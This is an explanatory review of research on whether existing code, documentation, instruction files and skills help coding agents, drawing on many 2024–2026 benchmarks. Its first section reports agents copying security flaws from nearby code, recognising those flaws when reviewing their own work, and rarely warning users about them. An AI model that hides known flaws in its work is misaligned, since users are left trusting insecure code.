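In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents write code when nearby code has a security flaw. They removed 20 pieces of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write them again. Each project had two versions, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check, such as making sure data fits in the memory reserved for it. The task was the same in both versions, and the prompt didn't mention existing code.

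GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it wasn't. The average gap across five agents was 35.4 percentage points. The researchers picked tasks where similar code existed, so the gap would probably be smaller for an average task. They also counted any code that compiled as working, so these figures measure safety more than correctness.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 other tasks, they built a web application in a folder next to finished, unrelated applications. Secure applications nearby raised the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by an average of 4.4 percentage points compared with having none nearby, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4 points.

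The agents often copied flaws that they could recognize on review. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. Yet they rarely warned the user about the flaw when they finished the job, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

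Agents that copy existing conventions copy bad ones as well as good ones, because code shows what earlier programmers did but usually not why. Text IDs in every file might be a deliberate choice, and a missing safety check in every file is probably an oversight, but an agent looking for a pattern to match treats both as the project's convention. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the security gap for all five. Telling them to be careful with existing code narrowed it, but in the web applications this also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with telling them to follow the style. The agents relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling good code from bad.

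Outdated code can spread in the same way. PyTorch's developers replaced the function `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, but plenty of older code still calls the old one. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models the opening lines of real functions and had them write the next line. In cases where a model used either the old or the new version of the right call, it chose the old one 70–90% of the time when the opening lines came from outdated code, compared with 9–18% when they came from up-to-date code. Those models are now very old, and a current agent can check the documentation or run the code. But an outdated call often still works, so running the code may not reveal the problem.

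Each copied flaw also becomes another example for the next agent to follow. Sun and colleagues found that neighbouring applications had more influence as their number rose from one to five, at least when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. Their experiments covered only one round of changes, so they don't show how quickly a real project would deteriorate.

The simple model above assumed that every decision the repository settles is correct. If one of those six decisions is wrong and the agent copies it 95% of the time, the chance of a fully correct result drops from 66% to about 3%. The drop might not show up in a benchmark, because code with a missing safety check can pass every test of whether the feature works.

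## Does surrounding code raise success in controlled comparisons?

Surrounding code clearly helps a model write code that has to call other parts of the same program. It is much less clear whether it helps with a task that makes sense on its own, such as adding tracing to a service, which is what the Hacker News commenters were arguing about. Few experiments have tested this, and each has a flaw that leaves its result uncertain.

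### Why scores from different benchmarks can't settle it

Comparing scores across these benchmarks does not show whether existing code helps, because the tasks, languages, grading and models all differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 15 out of 17 (88%) on Zero2Repo, close to the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, which would suggest that existing code makes little difference. Replacing the Zero2Repo score with OTelBench's 29% would suggest that it helps enormously.

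Zero2Repo's 88% isn't comparable even with results from other tests of building a program from nothing. PolyCodeEval, by a different team whose lead author is also called Yang, includes such tasks, and its best agent fully passed 22% of them. Some of the gap comes from the models, since PolyCodeEval tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are older than GPT-6 Astra. The tasks also differ. For Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, and they installed in advance the tools and libraries each task needed.

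The grading method alone can change a score substantially. GPT-6 Astra failed two Zero2Repo tasks but passed at least 96% of the tests on each, so a benchmark that averaged the share of tests passed would have given the same code 99.8%. Other Zero2Repo failures were far from passing. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, 51 of the 172 failed runs have no complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or never submitted anything.

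Comparing different tasks within one benchmark doesn't show whether surrounding code helps. *In Line with Context* (2026) sorted functions from real Python projects by whether they call, or are called by, other functions in the project. DeepSeek-V3 generally scored higher on the isolated ones. But isolated functions tend to be simpler, so the higher scores don't mean the model would do better without the surrounding code.

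### What a paired comparison holds fixed

A fair test of whether surrounding code raises success changes only that code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for instruction files. It also recommends comparing the results task by task and repeating the runs if the model's output varies much.

The comparison depends only on the tasks whose result changes when surrounding code is added. If surrounding code had no effect, a change from fail to pass would be as likely as one from pass to fail. The researcher can then calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. This is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if it is below 5%.

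A comparison can test the wrong thing even when the two versions of a task are well matched. Researchers can add code around a task that makes sense on its own, or they can take a task from the middle of a project and hide the project from the model. The second method doesn't produce a standalone task, because the finished code still has to work with functions that the model can't see.

*DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) asked models to write 1,874 functions from 117 Python projects without showing them the rest of the code. One of the functions belongs to an email library, and the developer's version calls `_command_and_check`, another function in that library. A model or a human programmer given only a description of the task could not know that `_command_and_check` exists.

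GPT-4 got 17.4% of the functions right when it saw only each function's description and opening line. It got 47.4% when it could also see the code above the function in the same file, and 53.0% when it could see the code above and below. The same model scored at least 80% on HumanEval, where the functions are self-contained, so the 17.4% seems to reflect missing information about the surrounding code more than the difficulty of writing a standalone function. Without context, GPT-4's code also called only 17% of the project functions that the developers' versions used, compared with 65% when it could see the code above. Much of the improvement probably came from learning which functions were available.

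*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) varied how much information models were given about the functions they needed. CodeLlama-13b-Python solved 35.7% of 355 problems when given only the functions' names and inputs, and 38.7% when given their full code. Adding written descriptions to the names and inputs lowered the rate to 33.0%. Hai and colleagues suspect that the model imitated the described functions as if they were examples. The models tested are long obsolete, but newer experiments use a similar design.

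### PolyCodeEval: the skeleton of a project

PolyCodeEval, from October 2026, makes several paired comparisons using 58 projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the task descriptions from the original code. They added tests where a project had too few, which raised average test coverage from 80% to 94%, and checked that the original code passed the tests. The table shows how often each model's code passed every test.

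| What the model gets in addition | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton, when writing a whole repository | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 22.4% | 31.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 20.7% | 29.3% |
| Code found by a search tool, when writing one function | GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 71.7% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| The rest of the file to write, when writing a function | GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 55.0% |
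| | Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| A harness and the repository, when writing one file | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 55.3% | 76.7% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 57.3% | 56.7% |

The skeleton comparison comes closest to testing whether surrounding code helps, because an agent can do the whole job without a skeleton. In one condition, each agent got a description and an empty folder. In the other, it also got the project's folders, file names, public interfaces and configuration, with the working code removed. Each agent fully passed five more repositories with the skeleton than without it.

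A gain of five repositories out of 58 could easily be luck, and Yang and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. Even if five repositories had gone from fail to pass and none from pass to fail, the p-value would be about 6%. The counts of fully passing repositories in each language show that some did go from pass to fail.

| Language | Repositories | Claude Code, without → with skeleton | Codex, without → with skeleton |
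|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 11 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Go | 12 | 2 → 7 | 4 → 6 |
| Java | 11 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| JavaScript | 11 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| Python | 13 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
| All | 58 | 13 → 18 | 12 → 17 |

Claude Code must have gained at least nine repositories and lost at least four, which gives a p-value of 27% or more. Codex gained at least eight and lost at least three, for a p-value of 23% or more. Both agents improved, which is mildly encouraging, but they worked on the same 58 projects with the same skeletons, so their results aren't independent.

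The skeleton also made it harder to produce a program that builds, meaning one that compiles without errors. Claude Code built 43 repositories from an empty folder and 36 with a skeleton, and Codex built 37 and 35. Java accounts for most of Claude Code's drop, from nine builds to three, and Codex's Java builds fell from eight to three. An agent starting from an empty folder can choose a layout it knows how to build, but with a skeleton it has to work within an existing one. With the skeletons, the two agents built equal numbers of repositories in every language except Python, so the difficulty may come more from particular skeletons than from either agent.

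Skeletons also raised costs. The cost of running all 58 tasks rose from $49 to $103 for Claude Code and from $15 to $37 for Codex. Claude Code fully passed more repositories with skeletons, but its cost per passing repository still rose from $3.75 to $5.70.

A skeleton contains no working code, so it has no examples to copy. The comparison tests whether settling a project's structure in advance helps, and the result weakly suggests that it might.

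### PolyCodeEval: single functions

The largest gains came from RepoCoder, a tool that searches the repository for relevant code and gives it to the model. The model drafts the function, and RepoCoder uses the draft to search again. Across 2,324 functions, this raised GPT-5.4's rate of passing every test from 48.8% to 71.7%, with a very small p-value.

Most of the improvement came from an increase in the share of functions that built within the project, from 63.5% to 85.4%. Among the functions that built, the average share of tests passed rose only from 91.0% to 92.5%. This closely resembles the DevEval result, in which the model without context had to guess at code it couldn't see. The experiment shows that a model working inside a project should be able to read it, but not that a tracing job is easier in a big repository than in a small service.

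RepoCoder also gives the model a second try at the function, which could help even if the retrieved code were useless. This probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because HCP, a tool that trims the retrieved code, reached 68.9% with the same model. But reading more code costs more. The total cost for GPT-5.4 rose from $46 without retrieval to $370 with RepoCoder.

Retrieval can also lower pass rates. With a third tool, AlignCoder, DeepSeek-V4 Pro's pass rate fell from 50.7% to 36.7%. Nearly all of the drop came from JavaScript, where the share of functions that built fell from 98% to 17%. AlignCoder's developers had trained its search component on Python and Java, so this is a failure of one tool on a language its search component wasn't trained on.

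Yang and colleagues also conclude that code from the same file helps a model write a function. They had the model write a whole file, then inserted each function from it separately into the original project. They compared each function with the same model's attempt to write only that function. Over 1,891 functions, writing the whole file produced significant gains of 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 11.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

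But the model may not have seen any existing code from that file. Yang and colleagues write that it had the implementations of other functions as context. That doesn't fit their account of how they built the tasks, in which they remove the file's implementation, leave a skeleton, and give a model without a harness only that skeleton and written descriptions. If this account is right, the only substantial functions the model could see in full were the ones it had just written. The gain would then come from planning the file as a whole, or from reading what the other functions were supposed to do, rather than from existing code.

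The p-values are also too low, because they were calculated as if the 1,891 functions were separate trials. The functions come from at most 150 files, and the model wrote each file in a single pass, so one mistake about a file's purpose could make several functions wrong. The 11-point gain may well remain significant in a test that accounts for this, but the 5-point gain is less certain to.

### PolyCodeEval: whole files

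Access to the repository helped GPT-5.4 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 wrote 83 of 150 files correctly from the prompt alone, and 115 when it worked in Codex and could explore the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues report a p-value only for the share of files that built, but the p-value for this 32-file gain would be at most about 0.2%, whatever the mix of files gained and lost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 86 files correctly from the prompt alone and 85 in Claude Code.

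In this pair, the harness gives the model a repository to read and also lets it work in steps, with tools to inspect and revise what it has written. Without a harness, the model has to produce the whole file, about 900 lines on average, in a single reply. Codex's gain could therefore come partly from being able to fix mistakes.

Crashes and timeouts partly explain Claude Code's result. In 20 of its 150 runs, it crashed or exceeded a ten-minute limit and produced nothing the researchers could test. It passed 85 of the other 130, or 65%, but the 20 missing files may have been unusually hard, so this figure isn't comparable with the 57% that Sonnet scored alone. In some of the remaining failures, Claude Code misread the repository, for example by calling methods that didn't exist or misunderstanding what existing functions returned.

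### Could the models have remembered the code?

PolyCodeEval's projects are public, and most of those from GitHub have more than 500 stars, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

A paired comparison partly controls for memorisation. If a model has memorised a function well enough to write it without help, it passes in both conditions, and the task adds nothing to the measured difference. Such tasks would make the gain from surrounding code look too small, because they leave less room for improvement. A harder problem is that surrounding code could itself trigger recall. Distinctive file names in a skeleton, for example, could help the model identify a famous project and recall how it works. The gain would then be real for that project but wouldn't carry over to a company's private code.

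In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) avoided most of this risk by using 20 projects that began after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. They emptied 366 files, one at a time, and asked models to rebuild each from the rest of the repository. More than half of the files had no documentation for their functions, so the models had to work out from other files what the missing code should do. GPT-5 rebuilt 37.6% of the files well enough to pass every test.

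ReCUBE has no condition without the repository, so the 37.6% doesn't measure how much the repository helps. Hong and colleagues did test the effect of finding the right code, by comparing the same kind of agent with and without a tool that pointed it to the files that call the missing functions. The tool raised the pass rate by up to 7.6 percentage points, which memorization can't easily explain. On moderately hard files, agents also tended to do better when they had looked at more of the calling files, but this pattern didn't hold across all files combined.

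### Adding a service to an existing system

In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026) tested a question much closer to the dispute on Hacker News, and their results are evidence against the claim that surrounding code raises success. They took four microservice systems, removed one service at a time, and had agents write a replacement. In one scenario, the rest of the system stayed in place, including the code that calls the missing service. In the other, the agents worked from written requirements alone. They used three services from each system and two prompts, for 144 attempts in total. With the shorter prompt, the agents passed the following average shares of the tests.

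| Agent | Added to existing system | Built from requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 73.7% | 96.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 75.9% | 98.1% |
| Code Qwen (Qwen3-Coder) | 50.5% | 81.9% |

The gap is large and too highly significant to be luck, but it could come from a difference in grading, because the two columns used different tests. Adnan and colleagues graded a service added to the existing system with the original service's own unit tests, which depend on its internal structure. They graded a service built from requirements with the tests of the other services that call it, which depend only on its outward behaviour.

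Switching tests was sensible because an agent that has never seen the original service will organise its own version differently. When Codex wrote a payment service from requirements, it created a class called `MoneyTransaction`, but the original unit tests used one called `Money`, so they wouldn't compile even though the service handled payments correctly.

The outward tests produced some odd results. The original version of Train-Ticket, a booking system with 41 services, passed only 81.5% of them, while nearly all the agents' replacements passed 97%. Every agent scored 100% on TeamSync, a student project, whichever prompt it got. Agents in the existing system could read the unit tests they had to pass, an advantage the requirements-only agents lacked. A fair comparison would run the outward tests on both sets of services. As it stands, the study gives no good reason to think the existing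 system made the job harder.

One properly paired comparison in the study offers some support for the idea that existing code helps agents. In the existing system, the longer prompt added a summary of the service that the agent had to replace. The tests stayed the same, but average scores fell with the longer prompt, from 75.9% to 50.3% for Codex and from 73.7% to 63.2% for Claude Code. In one service, Codex had found a necessary database setting by exploring the repository. With the summary, which mentioned the setting only briefly, it left the setting out and failed 12 of 18 tests. Adnan and colleagues think that the agents relied on the summary and read less of the code, and the agents did take in less text with the longer prompt. But across all agents and both scenarios, the difference between the prompts wasn't significant.

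### Jobs that make sense on their own

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on copying conventions has a nearly ideal design, but the task was too easy. The agents passed every run without similar code, so the experiment can't show whether such code raises the pass rate.

*Evaluating LLMs on microservice-based applications* (Yellin, 2025) used harder tasks. Yellin wrote new specifications for four services that run a public library, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each model wrote each service 15 times from the specification alone and 15 times with a small, unrelated example service in the prompt. The example used the web framework and database that the new service needed. The figures below are the average shares of unit tests that the first version of the code passed, excluding versions that didn't run.

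| Service | GPT-3.5, no example | GPT-3.5, example | o3-mini, no example | o3-mini, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholders | 26.4% | 59.3% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Books | 38.1% | 61.9% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| Borrows | 28.1% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Logs | 30.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

One example doubled or tripled GPT-3.5's score on three of the four services, but it barely changed o3-mini's score and may have lowered it slightly. Yellin found that GPT-3.5 often got the basic pattern of a web service wrong and needed the example to correct it, while o3-mini could already produce the pattern without help. Both models are now old, and current models can presumably do this at least as well as o3-mini. This suggests that examples of ordinary web code do little to help a strong model make a service work, though the model can still use them to follow a project's conventions.

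Examples may help more with unfamiliar libraries. Yellin also wrote a more complicated set of four services for a restaurant, and o3-mini passed only 11–24% of the tests on three of them. It repeatedly imported a function that the installed login library didn't contain, a mistake very similar to the invented packages in OTelBench. If hobofan is right, a working example from the same codebase should help most with this kind of mistake. But Yellin ran the restaurant services only without an example, partly because examples had helped o3-mini so little on the easier services.

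## Do documentation and instruction files help as much as code?

The Hacker News commenter dirtytoken7 suggested using documentation to test whether models fail because they can't recall a library's details or because they reason badly. Several teams have since run versions of this test on other tasks. Documents helped a lot when the model needed a specific fact it couldn't have learned in training, provided the model read them. General repository guides have barely changed pass rates.

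### What the test can and can't show

The test is informative because it changes only the information and keeps the job, the model and the grading the same. The answer is also useful in practice because a company can fix a gap in the model's knowledge with a text file but may need a better model to fix poor reasoning.

An unchanged score can have several causes, though. The agent may not have opened the document, the document may have lacked the relevant fact, or the agent may already have found that fact in the code or on the web. The model may also have made two mistakes, only one of which the document addresses. For example, an OTelBench solution that imports an invented package and merges two traces will still fail if a manual corrects only the import.

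Suppose a model gets the library details right in 40% of attempts and the traces right in 50%, independently, and needs both to pass. It passes 20% of the time. A perfect manual raises this to 50%, a gain of 30 points, even though 60% of the original attempts contained a library mistake. The test measures how many failures documents can repair, which may be far fewer than the failures in which the model lacked knowledge.

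A higher score is ambiguous too, because the document may have fixed a problem other than a forgotten library. It may have stated a requirement that the instruction omitted, or reminded the agent to run the tests.

### Documents for unfamiliar libraries

Liu and colleagues ran a strict test of documentation in NovelAPIBench, where usage examples helped a small model more than descriptions did. With everything about the right function in the prompt, the model solved 71.4% of the tasks it had failed three times without help. This result may overstate how much of the problem is missing knowledge, because the researchers kept a task only if a stronger model could solve it with the documentation. That rule removed many of the tasks that documentation couldn't help with.

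The remaining failures are hard to classify as either recall or reasoning errors. In a subset of 348 tasks, the model failed 100 despite having the full documentation. In 37 of these, it called the function acceptably but got the surrounding code wrong. In another 33, it chose the wrong function or avoided the right one. Training the model on other functions raised its score on this subset from 71.3% to as much as 85.3% with documentation but left it at 2.3% or less without, which suggests that using documentation well is a separate skill.

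In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, tested two ways to give agents documentation for functions too new to be in their training data. One was a skill, a folder of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when it seems relevant. The other was AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Vercel put an index of the documentation in this file, along with a line telling the agent to prefer these documents to its memory.

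| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill it could open | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

When left to decide for itself, the agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. The last row shows that the model did not have a reasoning problem, although the first two rows alone might have suggested one. The OTelBench agents that invented packages may also not have read the available documentation.

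The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and tended to miss what the project itself needed. In one task, it wrote the new page correctly but left out a necessary change to the project's configuration. When Vercel told it to explore the project before reading the documentation, it made both changes.

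Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but the published pass rates all fit a set of 19. If there were 19, the index raised passes from 10 to 19, a gain that is very unlikely to be luck. It is also close to a best case for documentation, because Vercel chose functions that weren't in the models' training data.

A later table, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 12 agents and 21 tasks as of March 2026. With the documentation, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5's from 19% to 52%. According to a footnote, the scores with documentation include additional passes, so they apparently can't be lower than the scores without it. Some of the gain may come from having a second try.

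Documentation helps less when the task involves more than a missing fact. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that use the interfaces of business software, such as calendars and file storage. Relevant documentation raised the overall pass rate by 7.0 points, with diminishing returns on complex tasks. On the calendar tasks, it raised one model's score by 12.3 points and lowered another's by 11.9.

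### Instruction files in real repositories

Instruction files typically describe how a repository is organised, how to install and test the project, and which conventions to follow, rather than documenting a new library. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, and the companies that make coding agents recommend them.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents under three conditions: no instruction file, a file generated by the agent's own model, and a file written by the project's developers. SWE-bench Lite supplied 300 tasks from popular Python repositories that have no developer-written file. CTXBench, built for the study, added 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories that do have one. Each agent ran once per task and condition.

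| Tasks | Instruction file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| | Generated | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% |
| CTXBench | None | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| | Generated | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| | Developer-written | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

Generated files lowered the average success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXBench. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance, but the developer-written files beat the generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038).

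The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. They also added 2.5 and 3.9 steps per task, respectively, where a step is one action such as running a command. Developer-written files raised costs by up to 19% and added 3.3 steps.

Detailed task descriptions raised success rates much more than any of the instruction files did. Many issues in the lesser-known repositories were vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write detailed task descriptions for CTXBench. In a side experiment, they rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, and without an instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions could see the real fix, so they may contain some hints, even though it was instructed not to give the solution away. Still, a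 clear description of what the user wants seems to help more than a general guide to the repository. The detailed descriptions in CTXBench may also have reduced how much its instruction files could help.

### A smaller study of harder cases

An instruction file can't raise the score on a task the agent always passes, and it is unlikely to help with one far beyond the agent's ability. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) therefore looked for borderline tasks, which an agent passes only some of the time.

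The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python projects: pdm, a software package manager; firebase-admin-python, a toolkit for a cloud service; and opshin, a compiler. Their instruction files ranged from 248 to 1,236 words. Khatri began with 12 tasks, then ran Codex on 84 candidates to find borderline ones. The final set had 17 tasks. Khatri tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on all of them and, to save money, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 15. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no file, three times with the project's AGENTS.md in its prompt, and three times with wiki pages it could open when needed.

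| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant. On the four tasks that were borderline for Codex, it passed 58% of its attempts with no file and 42% in each of the other conditions, a difference of only two passes out of 12.

The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculated that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would require about 120–200 tasks. Khatri also puts the effect below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but doesn't treat these as firm limits. Most tasks had the same result in every run, which left little variation for estimating an effect.

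Using Codex to choose borderline tasks also worked less well for the Claude half of the study. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one of them.

Khatri also examined near misses, which are more informative than the averages. In one Firebase task, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but Codex wrote code that retried requests after they failed. The code passed 109 tests and failed one. The project's instruction file, which Khatri rated excellent, never turned this failure into a pass. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository.

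That conclusion may be too strong. A sentence saying this project refreshes tokens early might well have fixed the Firebase task, and so might a similar function elsewhere in the code. The experiment shows the existing file didn't contain what the agent needed, or didn't get the agent to act on it. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for the particular task would help.

### Reusable skills

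Skills are more specialised than most instruction files, and the two largest experiments on them appear to disagree. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, a field that models' training already covers fairly well. Agents did worse when they first wrote their own skills than when they had none.

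The researchers' choice of tasks probably made the average gain larger. They rejected candidate tasks where the skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark shows how much skills can help on tasks where they matter.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, also found that in three of the tasks, the skill contained a grading requirement missing from the instruction. One task asked for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. Three methods gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, but the tests accepted only 3,878, which required a map projection named in the skill but not in the instruction. Across the three tasks, the average score rose from 5.0% to 79.6% with skills. The skills also contained other useful guidance, so the missing requirements may not account for the whole rise. Excluding these tasks lowers the average gain in Zhang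 and Long's data from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so most of the gain has another source.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from skills in real software repositories. The study took 98 public skills, had a model write ten tasks for each, and ran every task with and without the skill under four combinations of model and harness. The average share of tests passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. The harness loaded each skill at the start, so the result wasn't caused by agents failing to open them. In about a third of the paired runs, the agent passed every test both times, which left no room for improvement.

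One of the 98 skills covered distributed tracing, the subject of OTelBench. It raised the average by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Six skills had a statistically significant effect, four positive and two negative. With 98 tests at the 5% level, about five would look significant by chance, so some of these are probably flukes. The two largest effects are more convincing because they point the same way in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a Go library that reads configuration settings, raised scores by 17.7 points. Without the skill, half of the runs never used Viper, and the agents often wrote a fragile substitute. A skill for asynchronous Python code lowered scores by 17.0 points.

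Skills can also interfere with plain instructions. One task asked for four files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill had a very similar template that belonged in `.github/workflows/`, and the agent put its files there. It passed all 16 checks without the skill but only two with it. Agents imitated nearby code in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and they can apparently imitate a document's examples just as readily.

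A document's length may do some harm by itself. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) gave four models either a relevant web-development skill or an irrelevant one of equal length. Relevant skills lowered the share of tasks solved within two tries by 1.3 to 4.2 points and raised token use by at least 72%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.2 points with the relevant skill and 3.3 with the irrelevant one. The irrelevant skill made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so its small loss with the relevant skill seems to come from that skill's content. These models are old, and newer ones may be less easily distracted. But researchers who find that a document didn't help should check whether the harm from its length cancelled out the benefit of its content.

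### Why behaviour can change when the score doesn't

An instruction file may repeat what the agent would have found anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the rest of the documentation, including example code, from the CTXBench repositories. Generated instruction files then raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files. Engineers on poorly documented projects could therefore be right when they report that a generated file helped, even though it adds little in a well-documented repository. Folder overviews did not help agents navigate the repositories that kept their documentation, where agents took at least as many steps to reach a relevant file with an instruction file as without one.

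An instruction file can also give the agent more work. Agents used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file. The agents were following their instructions, so pass rates didn't stay flat because agents ignored the file. The extra work cost money but rarely fixed a solution that would otherwise have failed.

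Instruction files can help in ways the tests don't measure. If the tests accept two styles, a rule that makes the agent use the project's style can't raise the pass rate, but it may save a reviewer from asking for changes. A file can also save time. The opshin file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's study, adding the file reduced the average number of times Claude Code ran the whole suite from 3.67 to 2.44 per attempt, and the average attempt went from 45 minutes to 34. These differences come from only a handful of tasks and aren't statistically significant, but the warning is a plausible cause.

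None of these experiments directly compares a document with working code from the same repository. The closest is NovelAPIBench, but its usage examples were part of the documentation. One advantage of code is that if the project runs, its package versions and function calls work together, while a manual may describe a different version. A document can explain things that code usually doesn't, such as why two requests belong in separate traces.

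## When does an existing codebase make the task harder?

Jakozaur predicted on Hacker News, with good reason, that OTelBench scores would be lower in large codebases. Unlike an agent starting in an empty folder, an agent in an existing repository has to find the right place for its change, understand the code around it, follow the project's rules and avoid breaking other features.

Experiments confirm some of these difficulties. Agents solve fewer problems when the relevant information sits in several files, and they miss many of a project's rules. Messy code made almost no difference to the pass rate in a controlled study. The effect of codebase size alone is still unclear.

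### Finding the right place

Agents read very little of a large repository. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that agents mentioned about 50 files per task and opened only 6.5. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

A codebase's size may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If a bug report quotes a distinctive error message, an agent can search for that message and go straight to the right file, whether the project has 50 files or 5,000. The task is harder when searching for names doesn't turn up the relevant code.

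RepoMirage tests this with the task held fixed. Li and colleagues took the SWE-bench Verified issues and rearranged the repositories without changing what the programs do. They made three changes:

- They replaced direct imports, the lines that name the other files a file uses, with chains that pass through four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed the fix and put similar-looking fake files near it.
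- They moved fixed values, such as constants, out of the code and into separate data files.

All eight models solved fewer issues in the rearranged repositories. The average share of issues solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

| Model | Original repository | Rearranged repository |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% |
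| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% |

This is the best evidence that a codebase's layout can make the same job harder, but it probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary projects, since few developers leave fake copies of a file next to the real one. Renaming files may also have stopped the models from using what they remembered of these well-known projects. The agents spent more of their time searching and reading but often failed to move on to a fix. They did better when the workflow had them summarise the relevant structure first, so a better harness could recover some of the lost performance.

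An agent can also find some of the files it needs to change and miss the others. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* describes a task in a finance library called Strata that required changes to seven files. The agent changed two of them correctly and scored 0.32 out of 1. With Sourcegraph's search tool, it found all seven and scored 0.80.

Sourcegraph sells code search, so the example supports its business. The company also built the benchmark behind these results, which Jarmak (2026) introduced in *CodeScaleBench*. On that benchmark, the search tool raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong items, by 0.209 on tasks that spanned several repositories and by 0.085 on tasks in one. It's plausible that search matters more when the code is more spread out, but an independent test would be more convincing.

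### Using what the agent has read

A model can usually accept more text than it can work with reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a model that can pick one fact out of 128,000 tokens but can handle far less when a code change depends on how several files fit together. An agent that reads many files to be safe may therefore do worse than one that reads only the relevant ones.

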